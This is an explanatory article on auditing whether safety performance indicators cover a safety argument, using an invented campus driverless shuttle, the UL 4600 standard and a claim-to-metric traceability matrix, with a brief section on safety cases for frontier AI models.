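# Auditing whether safety indicators cover a safety argument

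## Safety cases, assumptions and field indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice was formalised in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before certification (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*).

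Developers write most of the safety case before the system enters service, so a good deal of it is prediction. Field metrics, which are measured on the system in use, can later show whether the predictions hold. But operators often monitor whatever data they have or choose metrics by engineering judgement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) set out to replace this practice in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. An audit checks the metrics against the argument itself to find out whether anyone would notice if some part of it turned out to be false.

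### How the argument fits together

The running example is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a university campus. The top claim in its safety case, meaning the main statement the argument is meant to establish, is that injuries stay below an agreed rate (C1). No test before launch could establish C1 directly, so the developers break it into sub-claims that tests can address: the shuttle detects pedestrians in time (C2), it stops within the required distance (C3), and a remote operator answers its requests for help within ten seconds (C4). In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) continue this kind of breakdown until evidence can support or refute each of the lowest claims. For the shuttle, that evidence includes detection test results, braking trials and call logs.

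C2, C3 and C4 support C1 only if together they cover the ways the shuttle could injure someone, so the breakdown itself needs a justification. Bloomfield and colleagues call the statement that gives this justification a side claim, and admit that outlines of safety cases often leave it out.

Bloomfield and colleagues define an assumption as a claim asserted as true without justification. The shuttle's argument has five, and one of them, A3, shows how much can depend on an assumption. If the camera and the lidar (a laser range sensor) each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If heavy fog instead causes a tenth of each sensor's misses and blinds both together, both miss the same pedestrian about one time in ten thousand. That is a hundred times as often, yet neither sensor's own record would look any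 different. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, list assumed independence of this kind among the mistakes they have seen in arguments for autonomous vehicles.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues separate rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. D1, the possibility that detection worsens at night, is mostly an undercutting defeater. If the developers tested by day, their results provide little evidence about whether C2 holds after dark. D2, the possibility that standing passengers fall when the shuttle brakes, is more awkward because it challenges the breakdown into sub-claims. All three sub-claims could hold while passengers kept getting hurt, and harder braking, which helps C3, makes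 falls more likely.

| Element | Statement | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Injuries stay below the agreed rate | Top claim |
| C2 | The shuttle detects pedestrians in time | Supports C1 |
| C3 | The shuttle stops within the required distance | Supports C1 |
| C4 | A remote operator answers help requests within ten seconds | Supports C1 |
| A1 | Pedestrian numbers stay within the survey | C1 relies on it for the predicted injury rate |
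| A2 | The test images represent the route | C2 relies on it for the detection tests |
| A3 | Camera and lidar miss pedestrians independently | C2 relies on it for the combined miss rate |
| A4 | Technicians inspect the brakes on schedule | C3 relies on it |
| A5 | The map is current | C2 and C3 rely on it, because the shuttle slows for mapped crossings |
| D1 | Detection may worsen at night | Threatens C2 |
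| D2 | Standing passengers may fall when the shuttle brakes | Threatens C1, even if C3 holds |

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. The argument elements are the claims, assumptions and defeaters, any of which could turn out to be true or false in the field.

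### From assumption to indicator

An assumption may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong after launch because the surroundings change or components start to perform differently than forecast. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give both kinds of change as reasons to keep checking a safety case in operation. For example, the shuttle's map goes out of date when the university moves a crossing.

Operators also change their own systems. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses practical drift, in which staff gradually relax safeguards to improve service, without meaning to subvert safety. Nothing bad happens after each change, so they relax more safeguards, and the clean record hides the rise in risk. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when the traffic is over the limit.

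The idea of a safety case that responds to such changes goes back to a conference paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015). It proposed to keep computing confidence in the safety of current operations and to update the argument as data came in. Denney later told NASA, in *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), that people had criticised safety cases, unfairly in his view, as documents that a team gets approved and then forgets. Habli's slides based on the 2015 paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe a cycle of identifying the sources of doubt in the argument, monitoring variables that stand for them, analysing whether those variables have crossed a threshold, and responding. One of his sample rules, for an assumption much like the shuttle's A1, removes the branch of the argument that depends on a traffic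 density limit if density exceeds that limit. Another sends an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence again when confidence in a claim drops too far.

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) credit the 2015 paper with the term "dynamic safety case" but find that this early work does not explain how to define the monitors or how to link a violation back to the argument.

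UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a metric, backed by evidence, that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". Ratiu and colleagues quote this definition from the 2023 edition. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) uses the same wording to refine the standard's looser phrase about metrics related to safety. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and a principal contributor to the standard, had noticed that people tended to use the term SPI for things that had little to do with safety. He gives the example of how smoothly a car corners, which does not qualify as an SPI. It matters for comfort and may or may not matter for crashes.

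An indicator therefore has a metric, a threshold and a linked claim. For claim C4, the metric is the time an operator takes to answer and the threshold is ten seconds. If camera one misses 1% of pedestrians, we need the safety case to judge whether that is good enough, because the answer depends on what the other sensors catch. Denney and Pai also require a stated exposure, meaning the length of time or number of events over which to compare the metric with the threshold.

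Assumptions can have indicators, as claims can, because an assumption is a claim that nobody has argued for. Denney and Pai's software links indicators to both. Defeaters, which are challenges to the argument, need an extra step before they can be monitored. For each element of the safety argument, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy write down a challenge that events in service could make true, and the evidence that would show it. For each item of evidence, they then specify what to monitor, the criterion to apply, and the result that should trigger a response. In their vehicle example, one challenge is that the object detector performs worse on the road than its safety requirement demands, and the monitor counts missed detections across the fleet. Another is that someone has modified the vehicle since the tests, so the test platform no longer represents it. The evidence for that challenge comes from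 vehicle change reports rather than sensors.

### Violated and satisfied indicators

Under the UL 4600 definition, a violated indicator falsifies its claim, because the threshold is the limit of what the claim permits. If even one help request waits eleven seconds, C4 is false as worded, and somebody has to change the shuttle's operation or its safety argument.

A satisfied indicator gives much weaker information. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can fail while its indicator stays within bounds, because the metric catches only some of the ways the claim can be false. The operator's log may show a year of answers in under ten seconds, but it contains only the requests that reached the control room, so it omits any call for help that a shuttle made from a spot without network coverage.

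Falsification is less clear-cut when the claim is about a rate, as C1 is. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows or part of a trend, and telling which requires the history of the whole fleet.

Denney and Pai use illustrative figures to show how much depends on the threshold. An aircraft taxis along the runway centreline, steered by a neural network that estimates its position from optical sensors, and a safeguard disengages the network when it goes wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions. Operators then delay the disengagement to free the runway sooner, and the safeguard fails 4 times in 10, which violates the indicator. The estimated probability of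 running off the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, roughly one and a half times the baseline, but stays in the same risk category. When the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and beyond the approved safety target. The risk could rise this far before any aircraft had run off the runway.

So a false claim low in the argument need not make the top claim false. Ratiu and colleagues say more generally that low-level violations are more frequent and less severe, because other safety mechanisms and margins stop them from spreading. But the threshold looks questionable. A safeguard that worked exactly 75% of the time, as it did in testing, would fail three or more times in about 47% of batches of ten operations, so one violation would be poor evidence that anything had changed. With an exposure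 this short, the operator would investigate many false alarms and might eventually stop looking.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or near misses after they happen, and leading indicators are meant to warn before harm occurs. Koopman and Kane give collisions in real-world operation as an example of a lagging indicator, and pedestrians missed by a single sensor channel as an example of a leading one. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends partly on the claim it is used to check. If the shuttle detects something late but nobody is hurt, that is an early warning about C1 but already a failure of C2.

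Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but they are slow to reveal problems when the events they count are rare. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, estimate that ten million test miles without a serious incident would still be a hundred times too few to show that a vehicle is as safe as a typical human driver. A campus shuttle might not cover ten million miles in its lifetime. If the university tracked only injuries, it could operate the shuttle for years with C2 false and see nothing unusual.

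Leading indicators have the opposite problem, because someone has to show that the early sign is related to the later harm. In its guidance on process safety, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that lagging metrics will not necessarily predict a future loss of control. It adds that leading metrics do not predict the future either, but they do give people a chance to act on developments. Leveson (2015), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, notes that earlier efforts looked for general signs, such as a maintenance backlog, that would apply across an industry. Leveson instead derives the indicators for a particular system from its safety-critical assumptions. For the shuttle, that would mean starting from assumptions A1 to A5, where an audit also has the most to find because nobody has offered evidence for them.

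### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now write safety cases too, or at least parts of them. Feakins and colleagues date this interest in safety cases to 2024 and find safety cases in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

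*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds its templates from the familiar claims, arguments and evidence. A typical claim is that the model cannot do some particular harmful thing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues think such claims are hard to support with the older method, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training and often have no agreed right answer to test against. Developers therefore argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A company that builds on another firm's model also has to assume that the model stays as it was at approval, although the supplier can update it without notice. That assumption has the same form as the shuttle's A5.

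Feakins and colleagues argue that work on safety cases so far mostly defends a model's release on the grounds that the developer could find nothing wrong with it at that point, and offers much less on decisions during development or the years after release. They observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is a small part of the argument. Their own example divides the argument between development, deployment and the period afterwards. The criticism seems fair for the early sketches but applies less to Lee and colleagues, who want to connect safety claims to live metrics. That connection is very important for inability claims, because a new prompting technique can falsify them without any change to the model.

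### What the audit asks

Large safety cases contain too many claims for each to have an indicator, so Ratiu and colleagues expect gaps. The audit identifies which elements of an argument have a metric that would reveal their failure, which have none, and which share a metric, so that one faulty measurement could hide several failures. The shuttle's argument has only eleven elements, few enough for one person to check by hand.

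## What UL 4600 requires of indicators and claims

UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for vehicles and other moving machines that operate without human supervision. It covers the whole safety case, and only a small part of it concerns indicators. Developers who follow the standard must link indicators to claims, but they decide which claims get an indicator and how to set each threshold.

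### History and editions

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit body that now issues its standards as UL Standards & Engagement, published UL 4600. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk that Mike Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave at a UL event in April 2018. A month earlier, a self-driving Uber prototype had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman, who worked with Wagner, became the lead technical contributor. After hundreds of comments, a panel of 31 experts approved the text. The panelists came from vehicle developers (including Uber), insurers, universities, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group.

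UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The second, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and assessment. The third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the latest edition listed in the American National Standards Institute's online store in June 2026, although UL had expected to update the standard about once a year.

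Much of the public commentary predates the third edition, and UL has changed some of the wording since. In 2021, Koopman and Kane set out to improve the standard's looser description of indicators, which was then in passage 16.1.1.6.1. UL appears to have adopted their definition by the 2023 edition.

### Clauses and prompt elements

Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case must contain. Each numbered clause states a requirement, followed by a list of more detailed points called prompt elements. Ratiu and colleagues list five grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. The first four run from strongest to weakest, and a pitfall is a mistake to avoid.

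The prompts are mostly reminders. Koopman described them to Mobility Engineering Technology as a list of "Did you think of that?" items, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre marks on fresh black asphalt. He said that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters", but the scope statement of the third edition, published by UL (2023), says they must consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. They can exclude a condition from the vehicle's operating conditions only if they argue that the exclusion is safe.

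In UL's example, a developer decides that the vehicle will not operate in snow. Unforecast snow can still start during a trip, so the developer has to argue in the safety case that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is rare enough at that location for the occasional stop to be acceptable. An exclusion therefore creates new assumptions to audit. If the campus shuttle's developers excluded snow, the frequency of unforecast snow would be another assumption to check in service, along with A1 to A5.

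### The provisions on indicators

The clause-by-clause account here comes from Ratiu and colleagues, who give each provision a sentence or less. Their summary is a good guide to where the duties are, but the exact extent of each duty is set out in UL's own text, which anyone can read online for free after registering.

| Provision | What developers do under it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1 | Include indicators in the safety case | Clause |
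| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Define the indicators | Clauses |
| 16.2.2.6.2 | Use leading indicators as well as lagging ones | Note |
| 16.3.1 | Collect violations and metric data | Clause |
| 16.3.2 | Improve the product using indicator data | Clause |
| 16.3.3 | Use other data to check and improve the indicators' predictions | Clause |
| 5.4.3.2 | Use indicators where evidence is hard to reproduce | Prompt element, a requirement |
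| 6.5.1.3 | Estimate the remaining risk from leading metrics and compare the predictions with lagging results | Prompt element, highly recommended |

Other provisions cover how to handle indicators when software changes (14.6.2) and how to record which version of the product the data came from (9.1.4).

*Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (Koopman, 2020) describes the kinds of indicator in the first edition of UL 4600. Some apply to the whole system and count collisions, near misses or traffic violations. Others check that faults and hazards are as rare as the developers assumed.

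One of his examples is a vehicle with two redundant computers. The safety case assumes that each fails once a year, but one of them is failing every ten minutes. Passengers notice nothing, because the other computer takes over each time. If the computers fail independently and each outage lasts a minute, the original assumption implies that both would be down together about once in 260,000 years of driving. With one computer failing every ten minutes, this would happen about once in five years. Counting collisions would not reveal the problem until then, but counting computer failures would reveal it on the first day.

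Some of Koopman's other indicators track surprises, such as an object whose classification keeps changing, and others track recovery from faults. For recovery, operators should measure how often the fallback mode activates and how often it works. If a fallback works 90% of the time when the safety case assumed 99%, it fails ten times as often as expected.

He also answers the objection that missed detections can't be measured because nobody can count objects the vehicle never saw. If three sensors vote and one disagrees with the other two, the vehicle still behaves safely, and the operator can log the disagreement as a probable miss. The campus shuttle has only a camera and a lidar, so when they disagree, the log does not show which is wrong. When fog blinds both, they agree that the road is clear and the log records no disagreement, so this method cannot check A3, the assumption that the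 two sensors miss pedestrians independently.

#### Collecting and using the data

Clauses 16.3.1 and 16.3.2 form a loop in which operators collect violations and developers use them to improve the product. Slides by Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, list testing, operations, procedures and training data as places where the root cause of an alert may lie. If the shuttle starts to detect pedestrians late, the developers may need to retrain the detector, or a technician may only need to clean the camera more often.

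Clause 16.3.3 covers data that does not belong to any indicator. For example, passengers on the shuttle might complain about sudden stops that are missing from the near-miss log. These complaints have no threshold or linked claim, but they would show that the log is incomplete.

Prompt 5.4.3.2 concerns evidence about aspects of the product that are difficult to reproduce. For example, the shuttle's developers cannot easily recreate the crowds of the first week of term on a test track, so any evidence they have for C2 in a crowd is hard to repeat. They therefore need an indicator that keeps checking detection once the shuttle is in service.

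#### Checking predictions against results

Developers can show that a leading indicator is related to the harm by following prompt 6.5.1.3. They use leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after all the safeguards, wait for the lagging results, and then recalibrate.

Suppose the shuttle's developers predict one injury for every 500 near misses. If the fleet then records 1,000 near misses, they should expect about two injuries. Six injuries would suggest that the prediction is probably too optimistic, because six or more would occur only about one time in sixty if it were right. Zero injuries would tell them little, because that would happen about one time in seven even if the prediction were right. A small fleet may therefore run for years before anyone can tell whether its near misses predict injuries.

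The note at 16.2.2.6.2 makes it unacceptable to rely on lagging indicators alone. A university that tracked only injuries on its shuttle would not comply, even if its record was good. But UL 4600 only highly recommends comparing leading indicators with outcomes. Clause 16.3.3 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to validate the predictions with other data. An auditor should still ask for the comparison, because a leading indicator that nobody has checked against outcomes may be no better than a guess.

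### Indicators and ordinary performance measures

Companies track many numbers that have little to do with safety, usually called key performance indicators (KPIs). Under Koopman and Kane's definition of a safety indicator, a metric that lacks a threshold or a linked claim is a KPI. A safety indicator's values must also be measured rather than calculated. Three metrics from the shuttle show how to apply this definition.

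Ride smoothness when cornering, their own example, fails the test because none of the shuttle's claims depends on it. UL likewise gives ride quality as an example of something outside the standard's scope. Smoothness under braking is different because standing passengers might fall (D2). If the developers answer D2 with a claim that normal braking does not throw passengers over, and set a limit on how hard the shuttle may brake in normal service, then braking smoothness becomes a safety indicator, even if the sensor and data stay the same.

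The camera's miss rate is clearly connected to C2 but still needs a threshold, which depends on the lidar. Suppose the safety case allows one joint miss in a million and the misses are independent. If the lidar misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a camera that misses 1% would give a joint rate of one in 100,000, ten times the limit. If the lidar misses only one in 10,000, the same camera would meet the limit.

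The number of days a brake inspection is overdue passes the test, even though it does not appear to measure driving. Its threshold is zero, and it is linked to A4, the assumption that technicians inspect the brakes on schedule. Koopman and Kane explicitly say that a metric can measure adherence to operational procedures.

The test has a weakness because, they write, anything not in the safety case is by definition not related to safety in the context of the standard. This usefully requires developers to show where a metric fits in the safety case before calling it a safety indicator. But if the shuttle's developers had never thought of D2, braking smoothness would be a KPI, and only the comfort team would have data about why passengers were falling. An auditor should therefore also check the KPIs, since one of them may point to a claim that the developers left out.

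### What the standard leaves open

In public accounts of chapter 16, each indicator needs a claim, but there is no mention of a requirement that every claim have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues expect any large safety case to have some claims without indicators. The public accounts are secondary sources, and a prompt element in the full text could require indicators for particular kinds of claim.

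The same accounts give no figure for how much coverage is enough. Ratiu and colleagues treat sufficient coverage as a goal the developer must argue for, and they say their own list of sub-goals is incomplete. Similarly, UL describes the requirements in its scope statement as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and expects design teams to add to the prompt lists.

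UL states that UL 4600 does not define pass/fail criteria for safety or set acceptable risk levels. Its scope statement treats what risk society should accept as a matter for law, policy and ethics. An independent assessor judges whether the safety case conforms to the standard, but that is a judgement about the argument. The shuttle's developers and the university set the C1 injury rate by agreement.

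UL 4600 sometimes names a metric without setting a value for it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examines clause 8.4.1 of the voting draft, on how well the vehicle perceives its surroundings. Developers must report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but the draft does not prescribe how to run the tests. UL has since revised parts of chapter 8, so the current clause may differ.

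Some human work is also outside the standard. UL 4600 covers the shuttle's transmission of data to a remote operator but not whether the operator can then drive the shuttle safely. The safety case must identify brake inspections as something it relies on, but the standard does not cover how to make sure technicians do them properly. The shuttle's developers would need another source of requirements for much of C4 and A4.

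### Should the standard set numbers?

UL chose not to set numeric limits partly because the industry had not settled on a technology or a way to test it. The standard does not require lidar, for example. A fixed limit on camera misses would be too strict for a vehicle with an excellent lidar and too lax for one with a poor lidar, as the shuttle's figures show. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman responds to the worry that the standard came too early by noting that it requires no particular technology or design approach.

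Passing numerical tests can also give false comfort. US vehicle regulations already include tests for specific features, but Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider passing them necessary but not sufficient for safety. A long list of topics is more likely than a pass mark to expose a hazard that nobody had thought of.

Koopman and Widen object that UL 4600's definitions let developers judge their products by criteria they set themselves. A product is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, which the developer writes. Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 with very different injury rates, and the public might not know, because a company need not announce that it conforms or publish its safety case. The criticism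 is more credible because Koopman led the technical work on the standard.

Koopman and Widen report that the San Francisco fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but delaying a fire engine creates risk. UL's scope statement covers the topic, since one of its examples is a fire scene with crowds, hoses and debris in the street. But the developer decides whether a delayed fire engine counts as a loss and how many delays are tolerable, so a company that counted only crashes could have met its indicators throughout.

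Indicators have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the shuttle's operators often took thirty seconds to answer, the developers could reword C4 to allow a minute, and the violations would stop. An assessor might object, but UL 4600 sets no numerical limit that would rule out the change. Koopman warns in a 2020 post on conformance that funding and deadline pressure can also tempt developers to drop clauses that matter.

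Developers can take numbers from other standards, which *UL 4600* allows them to use. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* pairs it with ISO 5083, which adds risk criteria and validation metrics. This helps only if the numbers developers choose are demanding.

The case for leaving out numbers seems good for individual indicators, whose thresholds depend on the rest of the design, but it is much weaker for the top claim. An injury rate means the same thing whatever sensors a vehicle has, so a regulator could set one without favouring any technology. Choosing the figure would still be difficult. Koopman and Widen note that a comparable baseline for human drivers is hard to find, and a campus route that no bus ever served may have no human record to compare with.

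## The matrix that links an argument to its field metrics

A traceability matrix is a table with the argument elements as rows and the field metrics as columns. A mark in a cell means that the metric would change if the element were false. Ratiu and colleagues describe a requirement under UL 4600 to link each safety indicator to a claim. An auditor can check this by reading down the columns, and can check whether each claim has an indicator by reading along the rows.

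An auditor builds the matrix in four steps: list the elements of the argument, list the metrics that people collect, mark and describe each link, and read the table in both directions. Finishing the list of elements before looking at any metrics helps, because someone who starts from the metrics can usually think of a claim for each one and may never notice the claims that have no metric.

### Listing the elements

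Claims are easy to list because GSN gives each one its own box. Assumptions are harder because people do not always use the GSN symbol for them. Some assumptions end up in context notes, which sit beside a claim and supply a definition or point to a document. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) repeats an example from the GSN standard in which a claim about a system's failure rate has the context note "System has no common mode failures". A common mode failure is one fault that disables several components at once, so this note is the same kind of assumption as A3. The standard recommends writing it as an assumption. An auditor who copied only the assumption symbols would leave it out of the matrix.

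Notes that only name a document are harder to judge. Suppose the shuttle's developers had never written down A5, the assumption that the map is current, and had instead put the note "Route map, version 4" beside C2. Graydon points out that such a note can be read in several ways. It might only identify the map that C2 refers to, or it might mean that the real route matches the map, in which case a moved crossing undermines C2. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), a data model for GSN software, classifies notes by their content. It treats "The contractors for this project are BTR construction" as a claim and "System design description (Ref Y)" as a reference to a document. The map note looks like a reference, so software that exported only the claims would skip it.

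Graydon's analysis of one later style of safety argument suggests a better test. In that style, adding a context note means claiming that the document is what its name implies and that it has every property the argument beneath it needs. For the map note, the claims are that version 4 is a map of this campus and that it is accurate wherever the shuttle relies on it to slow down. The accuracy claim is A5. An auditor who checks both claims for every context note should find most of the hidden assumptions.

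A context note also applies to everything beneath the claim it accompanies. If the developers had put the map note beside C1, it would formally cover C4 too, although C4 concerns how long an operator takes to answer, which has nothing to do with the map. The auditor therefore has to work out which elements depend on the note.

Defeaters need more detail than a single sentence. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) review 46 papers and present a standard card for recording defeaters. They complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Four of the card's fields are especially useful for the matrix: the claims that the defeater affects, the event that triggers it, how the operator will monitor it, and the risk that remains after mitigation. For D1, the trigger is darkness and the affected claim is C2. One defeater can affect several claims,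 so the auditor should record every affected claim.

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, asked three safety engineers with similar expertise to develop the same power supply unit and write its safety case. Their arguments had 98, 102 and 110 elements, and the ones they wrote for a navigation unit had 231, 227 and 246. Each engineer used different tools, which may explain some of the difference, but Wei and colleagues attribute it to how subjective the task is. The number of rows in a matrix therefore depends partly on judgement, as does any percentage calculated from it.

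### Listing the metrics and describing the links

The list of metrics should contain what people collect now, which may be less than the monitoring plan promised. Denney and Pai separate measures, which a system or person can observe directly, from metrics, which software calculates from measures. The shuttle's M2, the rate at which the camera and lidar disagree, is a metric that depends on two measures, so it fails if either sensor's log fails. The university and the developers collect five metrics:

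- M1: collisions and near misses
- M2: camera and lidar disagreement
- M3: measured stopping distance
- M4: operator response time
- M5: on-time arrivals

For each link, the auditor records its type, the data source, the owner and the threshold. There are three types of link:

- A direct test measures the very quantity in the element, in all the cases that the element covers.
- A partial test measures that quantity in only some of those cases.
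- A proxy measures something else that ought to change when the element fails.

Whether a metric is a direct or partial test of a claim can depend on where its data comes from. M4 is only a partial test of C4, although both concern the operator's response time, because the control room's log leaves out requests that never arrived. M4 would become a direct test if each shuttle timed its own requests, including those that nobody answered.

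Proxies need the most care, as Gohar and colleagues' card for a drone shows. The drone combines radar, cameras and position broadcasts from other aircraft, and calculates a confidence figure for the result. The safety argument is based on the assumption that several sensors make detection more reliable. But when individual sensors lose their calibration, combining them amplifies shared errors, and the confidence figure no longer reflects how well the drone detects other aircraft. In two of eight test flights, dips in confidence delayed the drone's evasive manoeuvres.

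The same card has some of the gaps that an audit should catch. Gohar and colleagues number the affected claim G1.2 in their text and C3.2 on the card, with slightly different wording. They also report delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit, which leaves the threshold unclear. The monitoring and mitigation field describes a change to the camera mount but gives no metric, although the defeater is still open, so the row for this defeater would be empty. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends explicit, version-controlled references from claims, assumptions and evidence to their sources. Such references would have made the mismatched claim numbers easier to spot.

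The shuttle has seven links:

| Link | Type | Data source | Owner | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to C1 | Partial test | Incident reports | University safety office | 500 near misses for each injury that C1 allows |
| M2 to C2 | Proxy | Sensor logs | Developers | 2.2 disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians |
| M2 to A2 | Proxy | Sensor logs | Developers | None |
| M2 to A3 | Proxy | Sensor logs | Developers | None |
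| M2 to D1 | Proxy | Sensor logs | Developers | None |
| M3 to C3 | Direct test | Braking log | Developers | Required distance at that speed |
| M4 to C4 | Partial test | Control room call log | Control room contractor | Ten seconds |

The threshold for M2 comes from the safety case, which assumes that each sensor independently misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The two sensors should therefore disagree on 2 pedestrians in every 1,000. A threshold of exactly 2 would produce constant false alarms, so the developers need a margin. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set theirs at 10% above the rate of missed detections in testing. This margin was acceptable because the test results were comfortably better than the safety requirement, so a small deviation would still be safe.

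The same margin gives the shuttle a threshold of 2.2 disagreements per 1,000 pedestrians, but it takes a lot of data to tell a rate of 2.2 from a rate of 2. At a rate of 2, the developers should expect 400 disagreements over 200,000 pedestrians, and chance alone would push the count to 440 or more about one time in forty. At 5,000 pedestrians a day, the shuttle needs forty days to collect that much data. The table should list the exposure alongside the threshold.

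Nobody has set a threshold for the links from M2 to A2, A3 and D1. Under UL 4600's definition, M2 is therefore an indicator only for C2. For the other three elements, it is a metric that might be relevant.

### Reading the shuttle's matrix

A useful rule is to mark a cell only if the element's failure would change the metric even when nothing else had gone wrong. Without this rule, an auditor could mark too many cells. Almost any failure in the shuttle's argument could eventually cause a collision, so an auditor could mark M1 against every row, and the table would look complete but give no early warning. M3 also fails this test for A4, the assumption that technicians inspect the brakes on schedule. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, but technicians could miss several inspections before the brakes wore enough to affect M3.

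With that rule, the shuttle's matrix is as follows:

| Element | M1 Collisions and near misses | M2 Sensor disagreement | M3 Stopping distance | M4 Operator response time | M5 On-time arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Injury rate | Partial | | | | |
| C2 Detection | | Proxy | | | |
| C3 Stopping | | | Direct | | |
| C4 Operator response | | | | Partial | |
| A1 Pedestrian numbers | | | | | |
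| A2 Test images | | Proxy | | | |
| A3 Independent misses | | Proxy | | | |
| A4 Brake inspections | | | | | |
| A5 Current map | | | | | |
| D1 Detection at night | | Proxy | | | |
| D2 Falls on board | | | | | |

Rows A1, A4, A5 and D2 are empty. If pedestrian numbers doubled, technicians stopped inspecting the brakes, the university moved a crossing or passengers began to fall, none of the five metrics would change until something else went wrong. D2 is the most worrying because a fall on board is itself an injury, which counts towards C1. M1 counts only collisions and near misses, so the university could exceed its agreed injury rate through falls alone while M1 stayed low.

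Each of the other rows has exactly one mark, so no element of the shuttle's argument has a second metric to fall back on. M2 is the only metric for C2, A2, A3 and D1, and a fault in the sensor logs would affect all four at once.

The column for M5 is empty because no claim in the argument depends on the timetable. The argument needs no such claim, since a late shuttle harms nobody, so M5 has no safety role. In other cases, an empty column sometimes means that the developers left out a claim, as with braking smoothness and D2. The transport office can keep M5, but it should not appear in a safety report, where a fifth metric would make the monitoring look more thorough than it is.

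### Filling the empty rows

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method of challenging each element is a practical way to fill the gaps. For the shuttle, much of the evidence that the challenges call for already exists:

| Element | What could make it false or real | Where the evidence is | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A new building attracts more pedestrians | Pedestrian counts in the sensor logs | A weekly count above the survey's maximum |
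| A4 | Technicians skip an inspection | Workshop records | Any inspection overdue |
| A5 | The university moves a crossing | Works notices from the estates office | Any notice that affects the route |
| D2 | The shuttle brakes harder than standing passengers can tolerate | Speed and distance in the braking log | Deceleration above an agreed limit |

M2 is a rate per 1,000 pedestrians, so the developers must already count pedestrians and could compare that count with the survey to check A1. The braking log for M3 contains speeds and distances, from which they can calculate deceleration for D2. Both gaps exist because nobody linked the data to the argument. The evidence for A5, however, belongs to another department, so someone has to arrange for the estates office to send its notices.

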